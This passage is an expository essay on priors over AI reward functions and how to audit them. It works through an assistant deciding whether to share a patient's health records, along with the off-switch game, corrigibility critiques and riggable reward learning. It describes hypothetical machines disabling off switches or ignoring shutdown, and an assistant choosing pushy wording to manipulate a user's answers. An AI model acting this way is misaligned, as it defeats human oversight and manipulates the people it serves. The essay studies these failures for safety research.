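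Sprungk can prove stability where Owhadi and colleagues found brittleness partly because he measures changes to the model differently. He compares log-likelihoods, so a billionfold drop in the probability of the observed value is a large change, of about 21. Owhadi and colleagues compare whole distributions of possible data, so the same drop is a small change if it is confined to a narrow range around the observed value.

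The guarantee also weakens as data accumulate, because Z shrinks. For example, a prior that leaves out w = 4 and one that gives it a probability of 0.001 are only 0.001 apart, but after Ben refuses ten camera offers, the posteriors are 0.997 apart. Choices that are very informative about w also magnify any mistake about which values are possible.

Neither kind of theorem is much help with Ana's records. The posterior for v is stable, in that a small change to the prior causes an equally small change in the posterior. But the assistant's decision changes when the probability of v = 20 rises by 0.0026, and no stability result can guarantee that a decision this close will stay the same.

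### One prior or a set

Watson and Holmes describe a strict Bayesian view on which robustness isn't an issue. The designer states precise beliefs, updates them on the data, and takes the action with the least expected loss. There are good arguments for this. The assistant has to accept or refuse every offer, and a single prior always determines which to do, apart from exact ties. A single prior can't dilate, so free information never has a negative expected value. The designer can also express doubts about the prior in a hierarchical prior and use other patients' choices to narrow it.

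The founders of the modern theory were less strict than this suggests. Watson and Holmes quote Leonard Savage on the "aura of vagueness" around many probability judgements, and Bruno de Finetti on the need to know what happens in a reasonable neighbourhood of the initial opinion. Those who would keep the whole set go further and say the precision was never justified. Pericchi cites a proof by Peter Walley that behaviour can be coherent without precise probabilities. On this view, a designer who can't tell 0.05 from 0.053 shouldn't let the difference decide what happens to Ana's records. A hierarchical prior doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it too produces a single mean for v that is either above or below 2.

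People also seem to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Watson and Holmes describe the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn contains 50 red and 50 blue balls and another contains 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single prior explains this preference, but a set of priors can, if people give weight to the worst case. This shows how people behave, and a strict Bayesian can reply that the preference is a mistake.

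Part of the dispute depends on why there is a set of priors rather than a single one. Following the philosopher Isaac Levi, Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish imprecise probabilities from indeterminate ones. An imprecise probability is a definite belief that nobody has fully elicited, so further elicitation can narrow the set. An indeterminate probability is a belief that is itself a range. Dilation means that someone can accept a bet now but expect to reject it whatever they learn next. Wasserman found this unacceptable, but Seidenfeld apparently did not.

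Once the choice model is fixed, the share of patients with v = 20 is a fact about a population, so the designer's uncertainty about it is imprecision that a survey could reduce. The weight to give people who refuse at any price may be indeterminate, and more elicitation might never narrow it. An auditor can use a class of priors in both cases without deciding whether such indeterminacy is real. Strict Bayesians can treat the range of conclusions as a check on their elicitation. They disagree with those who accept indeterminacy only when the range crosses a threshold and the assistant still has to act.

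The two uses call for different classes of priors, though. In a sensitivity analysis, Pericchi explains, each prior in the class must be believable on its own, so the designer should remove one that puts 40% of patients at exactly v = 5. If the set as a whole represents the belief, only its bounds matter, so the designer can keep such a prior.

### Sets of rewards in preference learning

Some recent work on preference learning keeps a set of reward functions without assigning them probabilities. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) learns the weights on a few reward features by asking a person or a language model to compare imagined trajectories. In one version, each answer is a constraint on the weights, and the method keeps every set of weights that satisfies all the constraints. For any two trajectories, it then finds the smallest and largest difference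 in reward that the remaining weights allow. It chooses the next question based on where the remaining reward functions disagree.

This is close to a robust Bayesian analysis with no base prior. Ana's three acceptances would imply that w is at most 2 and would leave v unconstrained. If v can lie anywhere between 1 and 20, the health-record offer is worth between −18 and 1, and the method doesn't show which values in that range are more likely. The designer still has to choose the limits of 1 and 20. Because the method treats every answer as a hard constraint, one careless acceptance of a camera offer could also permanently exclude Ana's true w.

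The method's questions suit Ana's case better than its bounds do. The method builds each imagined course of events by drawing each feature's value at random from its feasible range, even if the resulting combination could never occur. Features that always appear together in real offers can therefore vary separately in the questions, and a feature absent from Ana's past choices, such as health-record exposure, can appear in the next question.

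## Deciding what to do when the prior settles the answer

If the designer trusts the prior on v only 90%, the probability that v = 20 could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.145. At the lower end of that range the assistant should share Ana's health records, and at the upper end it should refuse. Her camera choices don't show which end is right, but the company still expects an answer. The designer can have the assistant act on one prior, guard against the bad case, or ask Ana.

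### Uncertainty matters only if it can change an action

Wide uncertainty can be harmless. Suppose a company offers a benefit of 25 for one unit of health-record exposure. The offer is worth 24 to Ana if v is 1 and 5 if v is 20, so the assistant should accept even though it doesn't know which value is correct. If the benefit were 2 instead, the offer would be worth either 1 or −18, and the right action would depend on v.

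Decision theorists capture this difference with the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better someone would do on average by learning the weights before acting:

value of knowing θ = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Here u(a, θ) is what action a is worth to a person with weights θ. For the offer with benefit 25, both terms are 23.05, so the difference is zero. For the offer with benefit 2, the first term is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 and the second is 0.05, so the difference is 0.90.

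The second term depends only on the posterior mean, so an assistant that maximises expected reward can usually ignore the rest of the distribution. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward function. If it can, the spread of the distribution also matters, because it determines how useful it is to ask a question. The spread matters too if the designer wants to weight bad outcomes more heavily than their probabilities alone would imply.

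### Four decision rules

Write P for the posterior from a single prior, and Γ for the set of posteriors from a class of priors.

| Rule | The assistant picks the action a that |
|---|---|
| Average over one prior | maximises E_P[u(a)] |
| Worst case over a class | maximises the lowest E_P[u(a)] for any P in Γ |
| Smallest maximum regret | minimises the highest value of max_b E_P[u(b)] − E_P[u(a)] for any P in Γ |
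| Average and tail | maximises λ E_P[u(a)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[u(a)] |

In the third rule, regret is how far an action falls short of the best action under the same prior. In the fourth, CVaR (conditional value at risk) with α = 0.95 is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. The designer picks λ, which is 1 to use only the overall average and 0 to use only the tail.

Refusing is always worth 0, so for three offers that each expose one unit of Ana's health records, the first three rules depend on these numbers:

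| Benefit | Average value of sharing at p = 0.05 | Lowest average over the class | Largest regret from sharing | Largest regret from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | −1.76 | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.15 |

The average rule leads to sharing the records every time. The worst-case rule leads to sharing only when the benefit is 4. The regret rule also leads to sharing when the benefit is 3, because it counts what Ana might lose by refusing a good offer.

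The regret rule depends on how the designer defines regret. Brown and Niekum compare a policy with the best policy under the person's true reward function, which is a stricter standard than the best action under a prior. By that measure, when the offer has benefit 3, the largest expected regret is 2.47 for sharing and 1.91 for refusing, so the assistant would refuse.

With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.95, the average-and-tail rule gives the same scores as the worst-case column, because both put 90% of the weight on the designer's prior and 10% on v = 20. In general, the average-and-tail rule is a worst-case rule over a class of distributions. Each distribution in the class gives weight λ to the posterior and the remaining weight to an alternative that makes no outcome more than 1/(1 − α) times as probable as the posterior does. A value with zero posterior probability therefore stays at zero, so if the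 designer left out v = 40, lowering λ won't make the rule account for it.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied a worst-case rule to features that a designer had never thought about. Their starting point was that a reward function written by an engineer is evidence about what the engineer wants, and that the evidence covers only the situations the engineer had in mind. They assumed that engineers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The posterior over the true weights θ is then

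P(θ | written reward) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·φ) / Z(θ)

where φ lists how much of each feature the robot collects in the training environment when it follows the written reward. Z(θ) corrects for how well other written rewards would have done there. If the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava drops out of the formula and keeps its prior distribution, whatever the engineer wrote.

The same would happen with Ana's assistant if its designer had tested it only on camera offers and written down v = 1. An assistant that took that value literally would accept any health-record offer with a benefit above 1. Inverse reward design would treat the written v = 1 as no evidence about v, so v would keep its prior.

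The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot heads for a target across dirt and grass. The training maps had no lava, but the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and the method reliably avoided the lava. In the harder versions, the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still did better than taking the written reward literally, but all methods did much worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that had never seen lava. No human engineers took part, and the researchers chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random.

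Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the robot out of the lava by sampling reward weights from the posterior and planning for the worst of them. The posterior alone would not have been enough because, as they explain, maximising expected reward would have discarded its uncertainty. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold.

Another problem with worst-case planning is that the result depends on where the designer puts zero. In Ana's case, refusing is worth 0 and sharing is worth 2 − v. The designer could equally set sharing to 0 and refusing to v − 2, which keeps the difference the same. The worst case for refusing is then −1, at v = 1, so a worst-case rule shares the records. Averages and regrets don't have this problem, because they depend only on differences between actions under the same weights. Hadfield-Menell and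 colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour in training. They expected the right reference point to vary with the situation.

They also suggested that a robot could use its uncertainty to ask the engineer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea, starting from the same model.

### Balancing the average and the tail

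Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) introduced the average-and-tail rule to reward inference in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They thought worst-case methods were too cautious, since a car planning for the worst might never merge onto a busy road. They also thought methods that use only the average were too risky for medicine or driving.

Brown and Niekum had earlier used value at risk, the loss that a policy stays within with a given probability. That measure does not account for anything beyond the cut-off. If v = 20 has probability 0.05, the 95% value at risk from sharing Ana's records is 0, but if the probability is 0.051, it is 18. Conditional value at risk avoids this jump by averaging over the tail. It is also easier to optimise, because with known dynamics and a finite number of states, standard software can quickly find the best policy by solving a linear program.

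The first experiment used no behavioural data, so the prior was the only source of information about the reward. A factory has to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement is expensive, and the cost of doing nothing is usually low but occasionally enormous. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced average reward but greatly improved reward in the lower tail.

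In the second experiment, an agent saw one demonstration that stayed on white squares and avoided red ones, then had to find its way from a part of the grid the demonstrator never visited. The policy for the average reward took a short cut through red. The most cautious policy crossed a single red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. Measuring performance relative to the demonstrator's made the most cautious policy avoid red completely. The two cautious policies differ because they use different reference points, which was also the issue in Lavaland.

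Brown and colleagues report that their method beat one that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst case, on both average and tail performance. They scored all the methods on the same posterior their method had optimised against, which favoured it. The comparison also can't show what happens when the prior is wrong. They acknowledge that good priors may be unavailable and point to Berger's work on robust Bayesian analysis. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

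### What a question to Ana is worth

All four rules take the assistant's information as given, but Ana is available to answer questions. Suppose the assistant asks whether it should share her health records for a benefit of 2, and she answers perfectly. It shares if v is 1 and refuses if v is 20, so asking yields 1 − p on average, where p is the probability that v = 20. Acting without asking yields the larger of 1 − 19p and 0. The value of the question is the difference:

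value of asking = min(18p, 1 − p)

At the designer's p of 0.05, this is 0.90, and it is at least 0.81 for any p from 0.045 to 0.145. Within that range, the better choice between sharing and refusing changes, but asking first is always best. The designer only needs to know that p isn't close to 0 or 1, not whether it is 0.050 or 0.053.

Questions take Ana's time, so the assistant should ask one only if the answer is worth more than that time. If the time is worth 0.1 to her, or £1 at £10 per unit, the assistant should ask whenever p is between about 0.006 and 0.9. An answer is worth more if it also settles later offers, and ten similar offers would raise its value from 0.90 to 9.

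If p is zero, asking is worth nothing, because the assistant is certain of the answer. Cromwell's rule excludes a p of exactly zero but allows 0.0001, which makes the question worth 0.0018, or about two pence. An assistant with that prior would almost never ask. An assistant also has no reason to ask when all its uncertainty lies on one side of the threshold. If it considers every v from 0 to 1.9 possible, it is quite unsure about Ana, but it would share her records for this offer in every case.

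Asking Ana directly also avoids the problem of dilation. A perfect answer about the health-record offer has positive value under every prior in the range, so a cautious assistant has no reason to avoid it, though it might avoid seeing another camera choice.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective normally has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective when off. In their game, a robot must decide whether to take an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

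Suppose the human knows U and allows the action unless U is negative. Waiting then yields E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options yields max(E[U], 0), which is never larger. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

For Ana's offer, the incentive is min{1 × 0.95, 18 × 0.05} = 0.90, which is the value of asking her. The incentive is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, even if it assigns a very high probability to the action being good.

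People also make mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. A robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is unsure and the human's decisions track U closely. The paper's counterexample is a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

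Deferring to Ana means doing whatever she says. If her answers are noisily rational with β = 1, she turns down 27% of the offers that would leave her better off by 1.

| P(v = 20) | Share without asking | Defer, perfect answers | Defer, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.145 | −1.76 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

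Deferring is still clearly best across the designer's range. But if p is below about 0.015, an assistant that knows Ana's answers are noisy does better on average by sharing without asking. At p = 0.01, a refusal from her would raise the probability of v = 20 to only 0.036, still below 1/19, so an assistant free to ignore her answer would share the records even after she said no.

A designer might want to inflate the assistant's uncertainty to make sure it asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

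### Carey's reply

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what that reward is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the machine's incentive to defer to the human disappears if it has the wrong prior or the wrong reward model.

In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the faulty machine takes the risky action regardless of what the human recommends. It is still uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change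 its action.

A faulty machine and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time and give a reward of −50, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected reward. The other cases can contribute at most 1.45, so no strategy makes the total positive. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

The negative total depends on Carey's numbers, and would turn positive if fewer than about 6% of machines were faulty. But the machine would ignore instructions regardless of those numbers. Ana's assistant would have the same problem if a programmer wrote the offer's value as benefit + v. It would then value sharing at 3 or 22, both positive, so it would have no reason to ask her.

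Carey shows that hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command can work better. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the machine ignores the recommendation. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the states in which the button works, the problem returns. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't fix this, because a large enough reward makes working machines shut down too. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior is wrong.

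### Later arguments on both sides

Carey also considered a proposal by Milli and colleagues for detecting a faulty model. The machine obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted the human's orders, and keeps obeying if the predictions were poor. Carey's counterexample is a machine that can't tell two actions apart. It would predict the orders perfectly, pass the test and then keep taking the worse action.

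In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that deference can fail even without programming errors. One reason is that the theorem on free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents with sets of priors may reject information, and exact updating is computationally infeasible for large problems.

Another reason is that people sometimes give misleading answers. In Neth's example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to Alice is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better. The threshold is so low because the assistant was already 90% sure and had little to lose from being wrong. For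 Ana, the threshold would be 49% with p at 0.05 and 1.8% with p at 0.001.

Defenders of the off-switch result can reply that a machine shouldn't always defer to someone who is often wrong. Neth agrees, provided the machine's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to free designers from specifying human values correctly, and specifying the right prior over those values may be just as hard.

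Ana's numbers support a position between the two. The designer has to know p to within 0.003 to choose between sharing and refusing, but p only has to be above 0.015 for the assistant to defer to a noisy Ana. Reward uncertainty therefore makes the designer's task much easier but doesn't remove it, and a designer who thinks v = 20 is absurd will fail at both.

Private information also complicates deference. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits old or new computers, and only the human knows which kind she has. Always asking earns an average of 1. Running code for old computers without asking, but asking about code for new ones, earns 7/4, because the old code does little harm on a new computer. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant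 can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows. If she knows less than that, giving her more information can make the best assistant defer less often. Similarly, an assistant that knows which companies leak records has information that Ana's yes or no doesn't reflect.

Deference may also fade as the machine learns. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI so sure that someone loves vanilla ice cream that it treats a request for chocolate as a bias. If the machine has learned the person's preferences correctly, losing the incentive to defer may be harmless, but a machine with a wrong model can be just as certain. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It would ask people about the colour, because it is uncertain about that, but it would never ask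 whether they want paperclips.

Supporters of the approach now make a more limited claim. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, and the paper leaves open whether designers can find priors that favour deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes similar conditions. The machine needs calibrated uncertainty about its objective and must treat human interventions as reasonably rational signals of that objective.

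Other papers try to do without the prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes the machine already tries to maximise human utility, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small fixed set of safety values and proves that it obeys shutdown commands in a version of the off-switch game with private information. For Ana, the equivalent would be a fixed rule that the assistant never shares health records without asking. This rule works for any p, including zero. The drawback is that the assistant asks even when the answer is obvious, and sometimes gets a mistaken no.

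### When the assistant can influence the answer

The calculations so far assume that Ana's answer depends on her values and not on how the assistant asks. Suppose the assistant can choose between a neutral question, which everyone answers correctly, and a pushy one, to which everyone says yes. Suppose also that a separate program estimates v from the answers and treats every yes as sincere.

| Wording | People who say yes | Estimated P(v = 20), averaged over everyone | Estimated value | True value |
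|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pushy | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

An assistant that maximises the estimated value will choose the pushy question. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) described an early version of this problem, in which an agent still learning its values has a reason to steer what it learns.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes learning processes by how much the agent can control their conclusions. A process is riggable if the agent can push its conclusions in a chosen direction on average. In an unriggable process, the agent can't change the average but may still influence which conclusion it reaches in which circumstances, which allows some manipulation. In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and learning resembles ordinary Bayesian updating.

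The table suggests a check for rigging. Under correct Bayesian updating, the average posterior probability equals the prior probability whatever the agent does. An auditor can simulate users from the prior, have the assistant try each wording, and compare each average posterior with the prior. The pushy question fails this check because it reduces the average from 0.05 to 0, while the neutral question leaves it unchanged. The simulation needs a realistic model of how people respond to pressure, which the estimating program's own assumptions won't provide.

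Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* uses his impossibility result with Mindermann to argue that a prior is of little use without assumptions about what behaviour reveals. Armstrong warned that an AI that assumes people know what they want and choose it fairly reliably could find that drugging them is its best policy. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that rigging comes from splitting the system into a clever actor and a naive estimator. A single system that maximises expected reward under its prior, as in CIRL, would know that a yes to the pushy question carries no information. It would value that question at 0.05 and choose the neutral one. If it wrongly believed the two wordings were equally reliable, it could still draw false conclusions from a yes to the pushy question, but it would have no reason to prefer that wording.

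Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that ordinary Bayesian updating can still lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the system correctly predicts that people say yes under pressure and no otherwise, but treats everything they say as a true report of what they want. It must then fit both answers with a reward function such as "Ana wants her records shared if someone has pressed her to agree". Under that reward function, pressing her is the best thing to do, even though no part of the system has deceived another. Shah agreed that a bad prior or update rule can lead to such results, and said his point was only about rigging.

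The counterfactual method in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In Ana's case, the assistant would learn only from what she would have said to the neutral question, whichever question it actually asked, so it would gain nothing by pressing her. But it would have to predict an answer she never gave, and the designer would have to decide which question counts as neutral.

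That decision is hard because some influence is legitimate. Armstrong gives the example of someone who expects to dislike strawberries but will come to love them if she is persuaded to try them. Most people would accept gentle persuasion here, but not an AI that forces heroin on someone who will then ask for more. Telling Ana that a company encrypts its files might change her answer as much as pressure would. Shah conceded that assistance games, the broader family that includes CIRL, don't come close to solving this problem.

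## Carrying out and reporting a prior audit

By the time the assistant asks Ana its first question, its designer has chosen a probability of 0.05, a maximum of 20 for v, a value for β and a wording for the question. Someone else may have to approve these choices without having seen them made. A prior audit gives that person a documented check of where the prior came from, what it implies and which conclusions depend on it. There seems to be no standard for auditing priors over rewards, but statisticians and medicines regulators have written rules for priors in their own fields.

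### Rules that already exist

A draft checklist from BaSiS (2001), a group working on Bayesian standards in science, included the reason for choosing a prior and the method of elicitation, if any. *Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics* (2017) introduced the WAMBS checklist ("When to worry and how to Avoid the Misuse of Bayesian ..."), which has ten points, some to check before fitting the model and others afterwards. Course slides from Utrecht University (2023) include instructions for students to log every decision they make while gathering prior information, and always to report each prior's source and exact form.

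*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) gives researchers the most detailed advice. They should state and justify the prior, run a prior predictive check, show the results under other priors, and publish code that runs on someone else's computer. If they make a decision, they should report whether it changes under different priors. When comparing two hypotheses, they should also report the minimum prior probability a hypothesis needs for the evidence to make it convincing. For example, if the data favour a hypothesis by 10 to 1, it needs a prior probability of at least 0.655 to reach a posterior probability of 0.95. For Ana's health records, the equivalent threshold is 1/19, and the assistant refuses when the prior probability of v = 20 is above it.

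Few researchers report this much. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles in which 56% left out the settings of the prior and 88% had no sensitivity analysis. Of 70 articles in epidemiology, 33 didn't specify the prior and 66 reported no sensitivity analysis.

Regulators can demand more, because a company needs their approval to sell a drug. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft for comment, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Its recommendations aren't binding, but they are concrete enough to translate:

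| What the draft recommends | Equivalent for Ana's prior |
|---|---|
| Specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol | Probabilities for w and v, their independence, the list of features, and β |
| Describe every source used, and every source excluded and why | All surveys, panels and language-model answers, including those that gave a different probability for v = 20 |
| Show that nobody picked the favourable studies | Criteria for including a source, written before the search |
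| Measure the prior's influence, for instance as a number of patients | "Worth 20 imaginary patients, one of whom has v = 20" |
| Plan analyses under reasonable alternative priors | The assistant's decision on each offer under each alternative |
| Simulate what happens if the data contradict the prior | Simulated users like Ben, who refuses every camera offer |
| Submit code, software versions and random seeds | The same |

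The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) is a first step towards the agency's own advice on Bayesian methods. The existing international guideline on trial statistics accepts these methods when the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are "sufficiently robust", according to RAPS, a regulatory affairs association. An auditor would have to define "sufficiently robust" numerically before applying it.

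The main American drug industry group praised the FDA's draft but asked the agency to weigh its documentation demands against flexibility and the burden on trials, as RAPS reported. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, wants stricter rules that would require every report to include an analysis without informative priors, and informative priors to rest on published research rather than a single expert's opinion. Oke also recommends translating a prior into imaginary data and examining the source of those data as critically as the source of the study's own data. This works well for v, because a reviewer who has no view on "0.05" can still ask where the 20 imaginary patients came from.

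### What doesn't carry over to values

These rules assume that the trial will produce data on the quantity in question. The FDA suggests comparing the prior's effective sample size (the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior) with the total information in the analysis. For v, the designer's prior supplies 100% of that total. It would still supply 100% if it were worth two patients instead of 20, because Ana's choices add no information about v.

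Mixing an informative prior with a vague one, the usual protection against a bad prior, fails for the same reason. The FDA describes this mixture as a simple way to rely less on old data when new data contradict them. But if w and v are independent, Ana's camera choices can't shift weight between the priors on v.

Oke's comparison without an informative prior also has no clear meaning here, because flat priors on different scales lead to different decisions about Ana's records. The FDA similarly warns in its draft that a prior meant to be uninformative can have a large effect on a parameter when the data reveal little about it. Basing priors on published research is good advice where such research exists, but researchers have published least about the values that behaviour rarely reveals.

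Finally, a drug trial measures an outcome that the company and the regulator have agreed on, but nobody can measure Ana's v that way.

### A procedure with an output for each step

The steps below combine these rules with the checks available for reward priors. Researchers have tried some of the steps, such as refitting under another prior, on reward inference, but nobody appears to have run the whole sequence.

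| Step | What the auditor does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Saves the prior, the choice model, the feature list and the code | A dated version that nobody can edit |
| 2. Trace | Finds out who or what supplied each number, and what the designer rejected | A source log |
| 3. List the decisions | Writes down what the assistant will decide alone, and where each decision changes | Decisions with their thresholds |
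| 4. Find the blind directions | Compares the features that vary in the data with those that matter to each decision | The decisions that more data of the same kind can't settle |
| 5. Commit | Chooses the alternatives, the class of priors, the tests and the pass criteria | A plan lodged with a third party |
| 6. Run | Simulates choices, tests small and large changes to the prior, looks for conflicts with the data, and varies the choice model | All results, including failures |
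| 7. Report what flips | Finds the smallest change that reverses each decision | A table of reversals |
| 8. Dispose | Allows the decision, requires a question, orders more data or forbids it | A signature and an expiry date |

Step 4 comes before step 5 because it needs no results and shows where the effort should go. The pass criteria in step 5 should test whether decisions change. A criterion such as "the posterior moves by less than 5%" would allow the mean of v to change from 1.95 to 2.01, which is enough to reverse what happens to Ana's records.

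The auditor also can't test everything. In Kruschke's worked example, which compares the ratings of two films, the model has six parameters and 27 constants in its priors. Trying every combination of three values per constant would take 7.6 trillion fits. He advises analysts to choose the changes that matter in theory or that a reasonable sceptic would raise. The auditor should write down these choices before anyone knows which changes affect the results.

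These rules leave open who may accept the risk that remains at step 8. In Ana's case, the designer and the companies making the offers seem clearly unsuitable, because the designer has an interest in the prior passing and the companies gain when the assistant shares. Ana can accept a risk to her own records if she gets a question she understands. For risks that users can't judge individually, such as the limit of 20 on v, the service needs a named person who is accountable for harm to patients and has the authority to turn the feature off.

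### Ana's audit record

Suppose the auditor asks where 0.05 came from, and the designer admits that it was a round number. The completed record might look like this, with one unit of benefit worth £10:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Prior | Version 1, set on 2 March, before Ana's first choice. w is 0, 1 or 4 with probability 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. v is 1 or 20 with probability 0.95 and 0.05. Independent. |
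| Choice model | Noisy rationality, β = 1 |
| Source | Designer's judgement. No panel, survey or log. No sources excluded, because nobody searched for any. |
| Decisions at stake | A: accept camera offers with benefit 2 (changes if the mean of w exceeds 2). B: share health records for a benefit of 2 (changes if the mean of v exceeds 2). |
| Data | Three accepted camera offers. No data on v. |
| Alternatives, fixed on 9 March | 10% contamination of the joint prior on w and v, with v at most 20; β of 0.5 and 2 |
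| Pass criterion | Same decision under every alternative |
| Simulated choices | Two problems. 26% of patients give away their records for nothing, and raising the benefit from 6 to 14 persuades almost nobody. |
| Conflict with the data | None for w. No test possible for v. |
| Result for A | **Pass.** Mean of w from 0.32 to 0.42 over the class, and 0.41 and 0.42 at the other values of β. Reversal needs 97% contamination. |
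| Result for B | **Fail.** Mean of v from 1.82 to 4.40. Reversal needs 0.2% contamination. |
| Disposition | A: the assistant may act alone. B: it must ask Ana first, in neutral wording. |
| Remaining risk | Mistaken refusals cost about £2.60 per offer on average. If 5% of people agree without reading, harm to those with v = 20 costs another 45p. Values of v above 20 untested. |
| Accepted by | Ana, for each offer she answers. The service's privacy officer, for the limit on v and the wording. |
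| Expires | After 12 months, or when β, the features or the kinds of offer change |

The 0.2% figure is lower than the 0.28% for the prior on v alone because here the contamination can also make v and w dependent. The requirement to ask her is much less sensitive to changes in the prior. Across the whole class, a perfect answer is worth at least 0.78, or £7.80, while her time costs about £1.

An auditor could therefore approve the assistant without approving the prior. The two problems in the simulated choices still need work, and surveying patients would be more useful than running more tests on a made-up number.

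### The Alignment Auditor

The closest existing work is *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to audit what a language model is optimising. The researchers first trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' behaviour:

1. They gave the original and the trained model the same prompts and treated the trained model's reply as the preferred one in each pair.
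2. They turned each reply into a list of numbers taken from the language model's internal representation, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers.
3. They gave the weights a Gaussian prior centred at zero, with the same variance for every weight and no correlations, and used the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
4. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. Each posterior was an approximation by independent Gaussians, fitted in 3,000 optimisation steps.
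5. They tracked the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. With independent weights, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so it falls as the posterior contracts.
6. They checked whether the inferred reward became more uncertain on unusual text.
7. They trained the original model again, this time on the posterior mean reward, and compared the outcome with training on the classifier.

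The inferred reward picked the preferred reply in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, which has one billion parameters, and in 77% for a model with eight billion. Both scored about 73% on a separate test of helpfulness. Training with the mean reward from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training with the classifier did. This is good evidence that the method can recover a usable reward when the truth is known.

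### What the contraction measures

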